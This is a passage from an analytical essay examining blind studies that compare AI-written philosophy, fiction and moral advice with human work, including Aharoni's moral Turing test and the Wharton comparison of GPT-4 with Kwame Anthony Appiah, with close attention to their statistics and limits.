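It is also unclear how hard the professors tried, since participants received only 40 yuan a year, less than six dollars, for work that included arguing carefully about free will. The description of the procedure mentions no matching of answers for length or formatting, and no check on whether readers had guessed which answers came from the model. By 2025 many of them knew ChatGPT's style well, but recognition doesn't obviously explain the model's lead, because their low opinion of AI philosophy would more likely have lowered its scores than raised them.

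It seems that the models got much better at short philosophical answers between 2023 and 2025, and that by the end this panel liked their answers at least about as much as professors' quick answers. The numbers can't support a general claim that GPT-4.5 wrote better philosophy than professors.

### Fine-tuning on one novelist's books

GPT-4.5 was a general model that nobody had trained to write like a particular philosopher. The nearest later test of DigiDan's method is the fiction experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, in which models and human writers wrote passages of up to 450 words from the same instructions. These included 20 sample excerpts by a well-known author, a description of the author's style, and a detailed outline of the new passage's content. First the models worked from these instructions alone. Then the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o, one of the models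 behind ChatGPT, for each of 30 authors, using that author's complete works.

The 28 writers also served as the expert readers but never judged their own passages. The general readers were 516 college-educated people. *ChatGPT aprendeu a imitar Haruki Murakami, Salman Rushdie e Kazuo Ishiguro*, in the Brazilian magazine Revista Bula, gives the estimated chance that each group would choose ChatGPT's passage over a human's.

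| Readers and question | Instructions alone | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Writers: closer to the author's style | 32% | 74% |
| Writers: better written | 19% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 53% | 80% |
| General readers: better written | 62% | 70% |

Fine-tuning raised ChatGPT's chances of being preferred on quality by 39 percentage points with the writers but by only 8 with the general readers, who already preferred its prose. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, since the first column covers 50 authors and the second only 30, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large reversal among the writers.

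The writers had apparently been reacting to habits that fine-tuning removed. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, flagged 97% of the models' passages before fine-tuning and 3% afterwards. Before fine-tuning, the more machine-like the detector rated a passage, the less the writers liked it, whereas the general readers did not mind. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that clichés accounted for about 16% of this link among the writers, so most of what put the writers off was something else. After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for essentially none of the link.

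The general readers also agreed very little with one another. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, is 0 when people agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. On the quality of the passages written from instructions alone, it was 0.41 for the writers and 0.08 for the general readers. The general readers' preference for AI prose was thus a slight overall tendency among many people who disagreed about almost every pair of passages.

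Two of these findings probably apply to philosophy too. Lay readers can't substitute for experts, since the two groups started out with opposite preferences. And when experts reject machine writing, they may be rejecting mannerisms that a developer can train away, which in this case cost a median of $81 per author. Results from an ordinary chatbot may therefore be a poor guide to how a fine-tuned model would do.

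It is much less clear that the fine-tuned model's success would carry over to argument, since removing clichés can improve a story but can't make an invalid argument valid. The outline also fixed what happened in each passage, so writers and models competed only on wording. The equivalent test in philosophy would give a professor and a model the same argument and compare how well they express it. It wouldn't test whether they could find the argument themselves or notice if it failed.

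The human side of the comparison was also limited, because the writers were imitating someone else for $75 a passage. One told interviewers that she had treated the work as a paid job and written under time pressure, according to Revista Bula, although the researchers had set no time limit.

### Essay-length philosophy in 2026

Essays would be a better test than answers of a paragraph or a page. In autumn 2026 Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell, philosophers at the National University of Singapore, ran the first AI Philosophy Competition. It aimed "to gauge the philosophical capabilities of AI" in a way that philosophers could see for themselves (quoted in Weinberg 2026, *A Request from an AI*). Entrants could submit up to three essays on any philosophical topic. AI had to generate most of the text, with some human guidance allowed, and entrants had to report how they produced each essay.

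AI agents could also enter, as long as a named human "custodian" handled the correspondence. An agent called Clips, which had generated an essay of about 2,300 words, emailed Weinberg about its difficulty with this rule. Entries closed on 31 October, and the organisers expect to announce the results at the end of January 2027. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and John Hawthorne. The three main prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, with a further $5,000 for creative methods.

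The competition should show what AI can do with a determined person guiding it, but it can't by itself rank AI essays against human ones, because it includes no human essays. One entry will place first even if all of them are poor. The judges also know that AI generated most of each essay, so they aren't blind to the source.

Even comparing the winner with a typical journal article would mislead, because the competition selects the best of many entries. If the quality of the entries follows a bell curve, the best of 100 will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and entrants may already have discarded many drafts. A fair comparison would mix the winning essays with the best human essays on similar topics, hide who wrote each one, and give them to judges who had not seen any of them before.

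As of early December 2026, no such blind test of essay-length philosophy appears to have been published. Two informal experiments used opinion columns, which are close in length, but neither was meant to test the quality of a model's reasoning. In *Can AI Replace Me Already?*, Richard Hanania told the models what arguments to make and asked his readers to pick out his own version from three of each essay. In *My students compared my writing against ChatGPT*, Sarfraz Manzoor gave his writing students one of his columns and a ChatGPT column prompted to make the same argument. Most preferred ChatGPT's and called it, among other things, better argued. Many were international students who missed his cultural references and had learned to value clear signposting. This is only an anecdote about one class, but it is suggestive because the two columns were supposed to make the same argument.

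In August, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude. Simon Goldstein, the philosopher who submitted it, says in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* that he supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors, working with Claude "the way a heavy-handed supervisor writes with a PhD student". Later that month, Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* reported that the journal would accept no more such work. The publication shows that a good journal was willing to print an essay of this kind, but the editors knew that Claude had written most of it and had no matched human essay to compare it with.

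Other AI text gets into print without announcement. Max Noichl (2026), in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, ran detection software on a sample of 11,954 papers published since 2021 and estimated the share for 2026 at around 12%. The figure depends on the detector and the threshold for a positive result, a caveat that Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) repeats. If the estimate is even roughly right, referees regularly pass papers that contain AI text. Nobody knows how many such papers they reject, so the estimate is no evidence that they prefer them to human-written papers or rate the two equally.

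### Should a reader care who wrote it?

In July 2026 Eric Schwitzgebel, who had run the Dennett experiment, argued that a text's source is useful information, whereas blind rating assumes that readers judge better without it. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes his case at length. He agrees that "a sound argument is a sound argument", whoever produced it, but says that readers have little time and often can't check the details outside their own specialities. The fact that a human expert wrote a text is therefore "evidence about evidence", a reason to think the reasoning is worth their attention. Schwitzgebel holds that this would be so even if a model had produced exactly the same words.

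His argument has two premises: that readers judge imperfectly, and that experts' texts are more often good than AI texts. An invented example shows how they work together. Suppose that half of the drafts by human experts are good, but only one in five AI drafts. A hurried reader approves of 80% of good drafts and 40% of bad ones. When she approves of a draft, the chance that it really is good is

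- (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 67% if an expert wrote it;
- (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 33% if an AI did.

Authorship would hardly matter to a much better reader, who approves of 98% of good drafts and 2% of bad ones. Of the drafts she approved, 98% of the experts' and 92% of the AI's would be good. Authorship wouldn't matter to either reader if AI drafts were good as often as the experts', which may soon be the case. Schwitzgebel says flatly that human experts "think differently and better" than language models, a claim one commenter on the post thought too self-satisfied.

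He also applied the argument to journals, where it is weaker. Dale Miller replied that publication in *Ethics* is already strong evidence that a paper is worth reading, so human authorship adds little. Another commenter countered that papers vary a great deal even in the top journals, so it still helps to know whose judgment is behind one. Eli Alshanetsky objected that editors have no public way to verify that a person wrote a paper, so they would have to rely on authors' honesty or on their own sense of what sounds human.

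The philosophers Kenny Easwaran and Daniel Greco, both judges in the AI Philosophy Competition, took the other side in the comments on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?*. Greco was uncomfortable with rejecting an otherwise publishable paper because an AI wrote it. He compared such a paper to a proof of an important theorem, which is valuable for the understanding it gives readers, whoever or whatever found it. Neither had seen many AI papers that good. Easwaran, who edits a journal, had found only one of about a dozen suspected AI papers promising enough to send to a referee. The ones Greco noticed tended to say very little over many pages.

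Greco and Easwaran rely on editors and referees to recognise a good paper from the text alone. Their experience is weaker evidence that this works than it might seem, because they could count only the papers they suspected, and a good AI paper is presumably less likely to arouse suspicion. They also judged quality and source together, so a weak argument may have made a paper look machine-written, and the suspicion may have made the argument look weaker.

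Matthew Braham also thought the argument should matter more than the author. On Daily Nous, he suggested that a convincing explanation of why brain processes come with conscious experience would be worth reading even if an AI wrote it. He then described marking one question on 49 ethics exams and comparing his marks with Claude's. He found that he had been lenient with elegant handwriting and harsh with scrawl. Braham meant this as a reason not to prefer human judgment to a machine's. But it also strengthens Schwitzgebel's case for wanting to know the author, because if handwriting can sway a professional philosopher marking his own exam, it is risky to assume that readers can judge an argument on its face.

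Knowing the author can also change how hard a reader works. A commenter called Meme gave half-written papers to Claude and sometimes got back a passage that was difficult to follow. Meme would have assumed that a human author's difficult passage made sense and was worth the effort, but didn't have that confidence in Claude. A reader who gives up on a hard passage won't find out whether it was profound or nonsense. Hiding who wrote each text puts them all on the same footing in this respect, but readers still won't know which ones deserve the effort.

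Daniel Groll doubted that readers' ability to judge would stay the same. He wrote on Daily Nous that better philosophy is of no use to people who can't appreciate it, and that they learn to appreciate it largely by doing it themselves. If they leave more of the writing to AI, he argued, they may lose the ability to recognise what is good in it. Greco agreed that passive reading isn't enough, but thought that people could keep practising without hoping to contribute anything new. He said he had enjoyed his college logic course while knowing that he would never prove what Gödel or Turing had proved.

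## Why did people rate GPT-4's moral reasoning above that of students?

Unlike philosophers and journal editors, most people who ask a chatbot whether something is wrong get no regular practice in judging arguments. Eyal Aharoni, a psychologist at Georgia State University, and his colleagues tested readers like these in the first moral Turing test of a language model, published in April 2024. The 286 American adults preferred short moral explanations by GPT-4, then the most powerful model behind ChatGPT, to those by students in an introductory philosophy course. When later asked which explanations came from a computer, they answered correctly about 71% of the time.

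The preference for GPT-4 was widespread but modest, and it was strongest on intelligence and rationality. Aharoni and colleagues' data give little support to their suggestion that readers may have recognised GPT-4 because its answers were better.

### Ten transgressions and twenty short texts

The researchers used ten scenarios in which somebody does something questionable. Five describe moral transgressions, such as a man robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, hitting a pizza delivery boy or shooting a dog. Such acts typically harm someone, and people judge them wrong even if the authorities allow them. The other five describe conventional transgressions, which break a social rule without directly hurting anyone, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral or eating with one's fingers in a restaurant.

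The human texts came from 68 students, who explained "in a few sentences" why they thought each act was or was not wrong. Two trained raters then picked the best answer to each scenario. They looked for at least 150 characters and at least one moral reason, and also considered how good the answer seemed and how far they agreed with it. GPT-4 got the same scenarios and question, and the researchers kept its first answer each time. The selection therefore favoured the human texts, which makes GPT-4's success more impressive.

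GPT-4's original answers were much longer than the students', so the researchers told it to be as direct as possible and to stay under 600 characters. The GPT-4 answers used in the study still average 405 characters, a quarter more than the students' 324. They also vary less in length, ranging from 331 to 467 characters, compared with 192 to 560 for the students. The researchers corrected the grammar in both sets and cut phrases like "In my opinion", because almost all of GPT-4's answers began that way.

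In the pair about the gunpoint robbery, the student writes that the robber hurt an innocent person, who suffered badly even if nobody fired a shot. The student adds that the robber's intentions were bad from the start and that he took a hard-working person's money to feed his addiction. GPT-4's answer is that the robber violates the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy by threatening his life with force and intimidation, and that spending the money on drugs would make things worse by prolonging a cycle of addiction and harm.

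The two arguments are nearly the same. Both condemn what the robber did to the victim and then mention the drugs. GPT-4's version is arguably better in content, since the idea of a right explains why threatening someone is wrong even if he is unharmed, while the student's remark that the victim works hard has no bearing on whether it is wrong to rob him. But GPT-4's version also sounds more like an ethics textbook, so a reader who preferred it could have been responding to the idea or to the vocabulary.

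### Ratings first, the computer afterwards

The readers came from Prolific and resembled US adults in age, gender and ethnicity. Of the 363 people who agreed to take part, 64 did not finish and 13 failed an attention or comprehension check, leaving 286. The article's abstract gives the number as 299, apparently the count before those checks. Most of the readers had little recent experience of talking to chatbots.

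Readers first rated the texts without being told that a computer had written any of them. Each reader saw the two texts in a pair side by side and answered ten questions, such as which text she agreed with more and which author seemed more morally virtuous. For each question, she could choose either text or say she had no preference. With ten pairs, that made 100 comparisons.

The researchers then asked who the readers thought had written the texts. The options were high school students, undergraduates, graduate students in philosophy and "some other source", which readers could name. More than half chose undergraduates, and only seven people guessed that a machine was involved. Seven is probably an undercount, because the researchers had left computers off the list so as not to plant the idea, and a reader with a mild suspicion could easily have ticked "undergraduates". Still, the blinding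 seems to have worked well, though it would be harder to find such unsuspecting readers today.

The readers learned only after this that a chatbot had written one text in each pair. They saw the same ten pairs again in a new random order and had to choose which text the computer had written. They also said how confident they were and why they had made their choices.

Participants tried to identify the AI's texts only after they had read all twenty texts and judged each pair in ten ways. By then, they could have noticed that ten of the texts resembled one another, so readers seeing a single pair for the first time might have done worse at identifying the source.

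### How large was the preference?

For each question, the researchers scored choosing GPT-4's text as −1, choosing the student's text as +1 and having no preference as 0. Each reader's total over the ten pairs could therefore range from −10 (always choosing GPT-4) to +10 (always choosing the student). The mean total for intelligence was −2.96.

To turn that into pairs, let *c* be the average number of pairs in which readers chose GPT-4, *h* the number in which they chose the human and *n* the number in which they had no preference. Then

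- *c* − *h* = 2.96
- *c* + *h* + *n* = 10

Adding the two equations and dividing by two gives *c* + *n*/2 = 6.48. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, GPT-4 won about six and a half pairs out of ten on intelligence, and the students won about three and a half. The last column of the table shows the same conversion for all ten questions.

| Question | Mean score | Pairs won by GPT-4, out of ten |
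|---|---|---|
| More intelligent | −2.96 | 6.5 |
| More rational | −2.40 | 6.2 |
| Reader agrees more | −2.10 | 6.1 |
| More trustworthy | −1.54 | 5.8 |
| More virtuous | −1.17 | 5.6 |
| Fairer | −1.12 | 5.6 |
| A better person | −1.08 | 5.5 |
| Less emotional | −0.34 | 5.2 |
| Less biased | −0.21 | 5.1 |
| More compassionate | 0.01 | 5.0 |

GPT-4's lead on the first seven questions is too large to attribute to chance, even after correcting for ten tests. There is no clear difference on the last three.

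The questions about virtue and about who is the better person are closest to the original comparative moral Turing test. GPT-4 passes on both, but readers chose it in only 5.6 and 5.5 pairs out of ten, respectively. Its lead on intelligence is more than twice as large. So readers rated GPT-4 as more moral than the students, but they were mainly impressed by how intelligent it seemed.

It is reasonable for a test of moral reasoning to look for intelligence and rationality, since a person can reason well about ethics without being kind. But these are also the qualities that formal vocabulary most readily suggests. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply to the experiment, attributes GPT-4's higher ratings to the style of its language.

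A third possibility is that readers sometimes preferred a text because they agreed with its verdict. The question left each writer free to decide whether the act was wrong, so two texts about, say, a man wearing a skirt to the office could reach opposite conclusions. Agreement can't explain how readers rated the gunpoint pair, though, because both texts condemn the robber.

Readers' answers to the ten questions were correlated closely enough for the researchers to average them into one score for overall quality. But the same readers who rated GPT-4 as more intelligent than the students rated the two about equal on compassion, so they must have paid some attention to each question rather than just picking their favourite text every time.

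### Why the effect size is large

The median reader's averaged score for overall quality was −1.40, which by the same conversion means she preferred GPT-4 in 5.7 pairs out of ten. Yet Aharoni and colleagues report a standardised effect size of *r* = −0.64 and call it large. *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests* reports that the usual guidelines set the threshold for a large effect at 0.50 in either direction.

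The two figures are compatible because *r* does not measure how strongly people preferred GPT-4. It comes from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works as follows. The researchers take each reader's overall score and rank the readers by how far they are from zero, ignoring the direction. Then they add up the ranks of everyone who leaned towards the students. If readers had no general tendency either way, this sum would be about half of the total. In fact it was only about an eighth. The test expresses the shortfall as a *z*-score, here −10.88, and dividing by the square root of the number of readers gives

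*r* = −10.88 / √286 ≈ −0.64.

*r* depends only on the direction of each reader's preference and her place in the ranking. If we divided every reader's score by ten, nobody's rank would change and *r* would still be −0.64, but the median preference would be a barely noticeable −0.14. The large *r* therefore means that most readers had the same preference, though it was not very strong.

### Which texts gave GPT-4 away?

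The researchers had predicted that readers would prefer GPT-4's answers but would not be able to tell which they were. The second prediction failed.

| Scenario | Type | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Tried on a shirt in a store | Conventional | 82% |
| Wore a T-shirt to a funeral | Conventional | 81% |
| Robbed someone at gunpoint | Moral | 79% |
| Charged a credit card | Moral | 77% |
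| Hit a pizza delivery boy | Moral | 75% |
| Ate with fingers in a restaurant | Conventional | 72% |
| Man wore a skirt to the office | Conventional | 66% |
| Ate in the boss's office | Conventional | 62% |
| Shot a dog | Moral | 59% |
| Set a fire | Moral | 58% |

Guessing would give 50%. Nine of the ten results pass the strict threshold the researchers set to account for running ten tests, and the fire scenario narrowly misses it. The average of 71% corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.8, slightly below the Dennett experts' figure of about 1, though those experts could also draw on his known opinions.

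Dolan (2024), in *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*, overstates the readers' accuracy by reporting that they recognised the AI's responses in about 80% of cases. In the original article, 80.1% of readers were right more than half the time, which is still far more than the roughly 38% who would manage it by guessing.

The readers and the model were the same throughout, so the range from 58% to 82% must be due to differences between the individual texts. Something in them made GPT-4 easy to spot in some pairs and hard in others.

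### Was GPT-4 recognised because it was better?

Allen, Varner and Zinser worried that a machine might fail a moral Turing test by being too good, and Aharoni thinks this may be what happened. The article presents this as one possibility "among other possible explanations". In Dolan's piece, Aharoni says more confidently that "people could recognize the AI because it was too good".

If that were right, readers should have spotted GPT-4 most easily where they thought it most superior. Their median preference for GPT-4 was −0.90 on the moral scenarios and −0.40 on the conventional ones, on a scale from −5 to +5. (These figures are from Aharoni and colleagues' preprint, because the journal version omits the decimal points.) Yet readers identified GPT-4 slightly more often on the conventional scenarios, about 73% of the time against 70%. This is the opposite of what the theory predicts, though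 five scenarios of each kind are too few to settle the question.

The preference also looks too weak to explain how often readers identified the computer's text. By the arithmetic above, a reader who picked whichever text she found more intelligent, and guessed at random when she had no preference, would be right in 6.5 pairs out of ten on average. If she went by virtue instead, she would be right in 5.6. The actual readers were right in 7.1. Someone who combined several impressions might have beaten 6.5, so this doesn't rule out the theory that readers went by quality, but it suggests that they were using some other clue.

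It also isn't obvious why readers would treat quality as a sign of a machine. The researchers asked how likely it was that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence, and the average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "somewhat". A reader who doubts that computers can be morally superior should conclude that a human wrote the text they find morally superior. Something like this seems to have happened in the poetry experiments. The theory is more plausible if readers recognised GPT-4 by a particular kind of quality. People may well expect a computer to be orderly and rational, and GPT-4's lead in rationality was one of its largest.

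When asked what differences they noticed, readers named word choice and length more often than the quality of the reasoning. About 70% named word choice and 70% named length. Fewer named how emotional the explanation was (58%), how rational it was (48%), its clarity or the variety of reasons it gave (both about 40%). Reynolds (2024), in *AI's moral musings seem more convincing than humans'*, a summary for the British Psychological Society, also suggests that structure, word choice and length, rather than superior quality, may explain the ratings.

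Readers gave these answers after learning that a computer was involved, which is a reason for some caution. In the blind ratings, they saw no clear difference in how emotional the two sets of texts were, but once they knew about the computer, more than half listed emotionality as a difference. Some may have noticed it only on the second reading, but others were probably describing what they expect of computers. The answers about word choice could partly reflect a stereotype too. Length is harder to dismiss, because GPT-4's texts were longer on average.

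A more direct test of Aharoni and colleagues' suggestion would be to check whether the readers who most preferred GPT-4 were also the best at identifying it. The researchers found no reliable connection between accuracy and age, education, political views or experience with chatbots. They don't report whether accuracy was related to preference, but they have put the data online, so someone else could check.

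For now, the most plausible explanation is that GPT-4 had a recognisable style, which some readers may have taken as a sign of quality in the first task and of a computer in the second. If so, it would be hard to separate the effect of style from the quality of the reasoning with these texts. Aharoni and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with texts matched more closely for length and other features.

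### What does beating these students show?

Aharoni and colleagues list other limits. They did not tell GPT-4 to imitate a person, and doing so might have made it harder to detect. They took one answer per scenario from a single model, although such models can respond differently each time. The students, the readers and probably much of GPT-4's training data came from Western societies. The researchers also suggest that the task may have been too simple, and that a harder version could use texts by graduate students or faculty with training in ethics. A later experiment compared a newer model, GPT-4o, with the professional ethicist Kwame Anthony Appiah. The model did better on almost every measure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

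They also deny that the result shows GPT-4 to have moral intelligence. They point out that criminal psychopaths can also tell moral from conventional transgressions, and GPT-4's high ratings for rationality but not for compassion remind them of people who "know the words but not the music". The doubt is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't fit the ratings very well. A score of zero on compassion means that readers found GPT-4 about as compassionate as the students, not that they found it cold.

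With 286 readers, we can be confident about how American adults respond to these twenty texts. But the experiment has only ten pairs of texts, so if two or three of the students' answers happened to be weak, they could account for much of GPT-4's average lead. More readers wouldn't help with that. To learn whether people generally prefer GPT-4's moral explanations to students', the researchers would need many more scenarios and several texts by each kind of writer.

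The students' task may also help explain the ratings. For the moral scenarios, they had to explain in a few sentences why it is wrong to rob someone or to hit a delivery boy, rather than defend a contested position or weigh serious considerations against each other. Hardly anyone needs persuading that these acts are wrong, so the answers had more room to differ in how well they were written than in how well they were reasoned. The conventional scenarios ask for slightly more thought, because a good answer has to separate what is rude from what is wrong, and GPT-4's lead was smaller there. This is consistent with readers rewarding a well-written statement of the obvious, though Aharoni and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have given more impartial and nuanced justifications on the moral items.

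A similar experiment with newer models and more detailed questions also found a modest advantage. For *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) collected answers to 12 published moral scenarios from six language models and from 22 people without training in philosophy. They kept the best human answer to each scenario, and 590 other people then compared the answers in pairs on five questions. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any question. GPT-4o did best overall, and its largest lead was in picking out the morally relevant features of a case. In the researchers' statistical model, that lead corresponds to about a 58% chance of beating the human answer.

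On the question of who gave better reasons for why those features matter, GPT-4o's chance was about 54%, and none of the other five models did reliably better than the human answers. The models had the least advantage on this question, which is probably the closest of the five to what people usually mean by moral reasoning.

Kilov and colleagues describe outdoing the general public as "a relatively low bar". They also argue that the hardest part of a real moral problem is noticing the morally important facts among many irrelevant ones, and that ready-made scenarios remove this step by leaving the irrelevant facts out. When the researchers wrote new scenarios that added many other details to the relevant facts, several of the models did significantly worse than people at picking out those facts. Aharoni's gunpoint scenario contains a man, a gun, a victim and a motive, so whoever answered it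 hardly had to search for what mattered.

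## Do experts rank AI ethical advice as lay readers do?

Researchers have also compared language models with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a much stronger competitor than students on an introductory course. He is a philosopher at New York University who answers readers' moral problems in The Ethicist, a weekly column in the *New York Times* magazine. Lay readers who compared his advice with a language model's, without being told which was which, slightly preferred the model's. In one of these experiments, ethics scholars and clergy also leaned towards the model's advice, but only 11 of them chose directly between the two texts, too few to show whether experts in general would agree with lay readers.

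### GPT-4o against the columnist

In an early comparison with professionals, *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) took 50 questions from ten well-known advice columns of various kinds. Each of 404 people read one question with the columnist's answer and ChatGPT's, and they found ChatGPT's advice more balanced, complete and empathetic. But most advice columnists aren't moral philosophers, and they aren't hired mainly for their arguments.

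In 2025, Danica Dillion, a PhD student at the University of North Carolina, her adviser Kurt Gray and their colleagues published two experiments on moral questions, both with American adults. In the first, The Decoder reports, 501 people rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5, an older model, and by other participants. The raters found the model's explanations slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful.

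In the second experiment, 900 people rated advice by GPT-4o and by Appiah on 50 dilemmas from his column. GPT-4o scored slightly higher on nearly every measure, including moral correctness. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, summarise the ratings as "slightly superior". The exception was nuance, where The Decoder reports no significant difference, though a column in Scientific American lists nuance among the model's advantages. One would expect a professional philosopher to do best on nuance, but by The Decoder's account Appiah did not score significantly higher there either.

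The Decoder also reports that GPT-4o used more moral and positive words than Appiah, which could explain some but not all of its lead. The readers were ordinary adults, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who know more about ethics would have been as impressed.

### Twenty dilemmas and an imitation of Appiah

In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, point out that lay readers might miss subtle flaws in a model's reasoning. For a pilot study in autumn 2023, they therefore recruited three groups of judges: 100 lay readers from Prolific, 69 Wharton MBA students, and a panel of 18 scholars and clergy, 17 of whom responded.

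*Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023), an earlier working paper on the pilot, describes the panel as 13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi, recruited mostly through the researchers' contacts. Only three of the academics worked in the United States, because the researchers wanted people who were unlikely to have read the column. Each expert received a $250 gift card, for themselves or for a charity.

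The judges read 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, published between May and August 2023. One letter writer wondered whether people who leave their things on a beach at dawn have really claimed the spot. Another asked whether to warn a 100-year-old woman that she was about to be evicted from her lifelong home.

GPT-4 wrote one answer to each dilemma. The researchers gave it one of Appiah's replies as a sample and told it to write in a similar style. They kept revising these instructions until the answers matched his in length and layout, but say they did not assess the content while doing so. Appiah's replies averaged 343 words and GPT-4's averaged 323, a much closer match than in Aharoni's experiment.

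The prose was harder to match than the length and layout. In the sample, Appiah asks whether the parents' scheme is wise or decent and answers, "I fear that it is neither." One of GPT-4's replies begins with a quandary that "swirls around issues" and soon mentions a "chasm of mistrust". Meincke and colleagues believe that keeping the style consistent let them compare quality alone, which seems too strong. Matching length and layout ruled those out as explanations, but a reader could still like or dislike the model's way of writing.

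GPT-4 wrote the "chasm" reply to a man whose secret trust fund pays him $25,000 a month. His spouse, a doctor, believes he works as a consultant, and he asks whether to reveal the truth. The reply clearly favours telling the spouse and makes one very good point, that the spouse can't make informed decisions about their shared life without knowing about the money.

But the reply also has two weaknesses. It treats the man's fault as withholding information and never mentions that he invented a job, a lie that is presumably harder to forgive. It also suggests that the spouse might have worked less "knowing there was a safety net", although the man says he has repeatedly told the spouse there is no need to work. An expert might have noticed both problems and still found the advice useful. The researchers recorded scores and choices but not reasons, so we can't tell whether anyone noticed them.

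### What did the three groups prefer?

Some judges saw one answer at a time and rated how useful it would be to the person with the dilemma, from 1 to 7. Others saw both answers and had to choose the more useful one. Nobody told either group where the answers came from. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the choices, roughly the range of true preferences that fit the data.

| Judges | Appiah's mean rating | GPT-4's mean rating | Chose GPT-4 | 95% interval |
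|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay readers | 5.05 | 5.06 | 59.6% | 53–68% |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 51.3% | 43–60% |
| Experts | 4.94 | 4.92 | 55.5% | 34–75% |

Each group rated GPT-4's and Appiah's advice almost identically. GPT-4 scored 0.11 points higher across all three groups in a statistical model that adjusts for how generous the raters were and how difficult the dilemmas were, with an interval from 0.26 points lower to 0.48 higher. This is decent evidence that readers overall didn't find Appiah's advice much more useful than GPT-4's.

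It is much weaker evidence about experts, because only six of them gave ratings, 60 in all. Their ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.35. Even if we treat every rating as independent and assume that half went to each source, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

1.35 × √(1/30 + 1/30) ≈ 0.35.

A true difference of 0.7 points in either direction would therefore be compatible with what the six experts said.

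The direct choices have the same problem. The other 11 experts made ten choices each and picked GPT-4's advice 61 times out of 110. Meincke and colleagues report this preference as an odds ratio of 1.23, with an interval from 0.51 to 3.00. An odds ratio of *r* means choosing the AI in a proportion *r*/(1 + *r*) of cases, so the two ends of the interval are

- 0.51 / 1.51 ≈ 34%
- 3.00 / 4.00 = 75%

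The data are consistent with experts preferring the AI's advice three times out of four, preferring Appiah's about two times out of three, or anything in between. Three times out of four would be a stronger preference for the AI than the lay readers showed.

(The same conversion exposes a probable misprint in the article. It gives the lower limit of the MBA students' odds ratio as 0.95, but the coefficient printed beside it implies 0.75, and the table above uses that figure.)

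The experts' interval is so wide because there were so few of them. If 110 different experts had each made one choice, the interval would have run only from about 46% to 65%. Ten choices by one person provide less information than ten choices by ten people, since someone who likes plain advice may pick the plainer answer every time. The extra width suggests that choices leaned quite strongly in different directions depending on the expert or the dilemma.

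The lay readers' interval lies entirely inside the experts', so we can't tell from the pilot whether experts like AI advice more than lay readers do, less, or equally. The experts' interval is about three times as wide on the statistical model's logarithmic scale. To measure the experts' preference as precisely as the lay readers', the researchers would have needed about nine times as many experts, or roughly 100, if they varied as much as these 11.

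Meincke and colleagues nevertheless conclude that human experts judge the model's advice "as equally valuable" as Appiah's. Meincke also called the result across the three groups "a super close tie" in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine. That is a fair description of the lay readers' ratings, but failing to find a difference with only 11 experts does not show that there is none.

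Terwiesch and Meincke consider a related worry, that random answers would also have produced a tie. They reply that the lay readers, the group most likely to answer carelessly, showed a significant preference, and that nearly all the experts wrote to say how hard it was to guess which answers were AI-generated. The response times are also evidence against pure carelessness, since the researchers discarded 46 of the MBA students' responses for taking less than 20 seconds but none of the experts'.

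This answers the objection that the experts didn't try, but people can try hard and still miss a real difference in quality. Adding a third answer with a serious reasoning error to each dilemma would have been a simple way to test for this. If the experts had marked that answer down, their tie between Appiah and GPT-4 would be much stronger evidence that the two gave equally good advice.

### Choosing an adviser before and after seeing the advice

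In 2025, the Wharton team ran its main experiment, which tested whether people would accept ethical advice from a machine at all. The journal had approved the plan in advance, which makes it harder to adjust the hypotheses to fit the results. The final sample was 642 lay readers in three groups, and each reader considered five of the same 20 dilemmas.

| What the group saw | Chose the human | Chose the AI |
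|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 72.6% | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 46.3% | 53.7% |

Meincke and colleagues attribute most of the change from the first row to the second to readers seeing how good the AI's advice was, but they acknowledge that the question also changed. The first group said whether they would rather *receive* advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT, while the second group said which piece of advice was more *useful*. Someone could find ChatGPT's answer more useful and still prefer to talk to a person about an unhappy marriage, so the fall of 19 percentage points probably overstates how far the advice changed readers' minds.

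The second and third groups answered the same question about the same texts, and only the labels differed. The AI scored about seven percentage points lower when the sources were named. The usefulness ratings shifted in the same direction. Appiah's advice led by 0.28 points on the seven-point scale when readers knew it was his, and trailed by an insignificant 0.11 when they didn't. Shryock's *People are skeptical of AI's role in moral decision-making, study finds* describes a University of Kent experiment in which people also preferred a human moral adviser to an AI one that gave identical advice.

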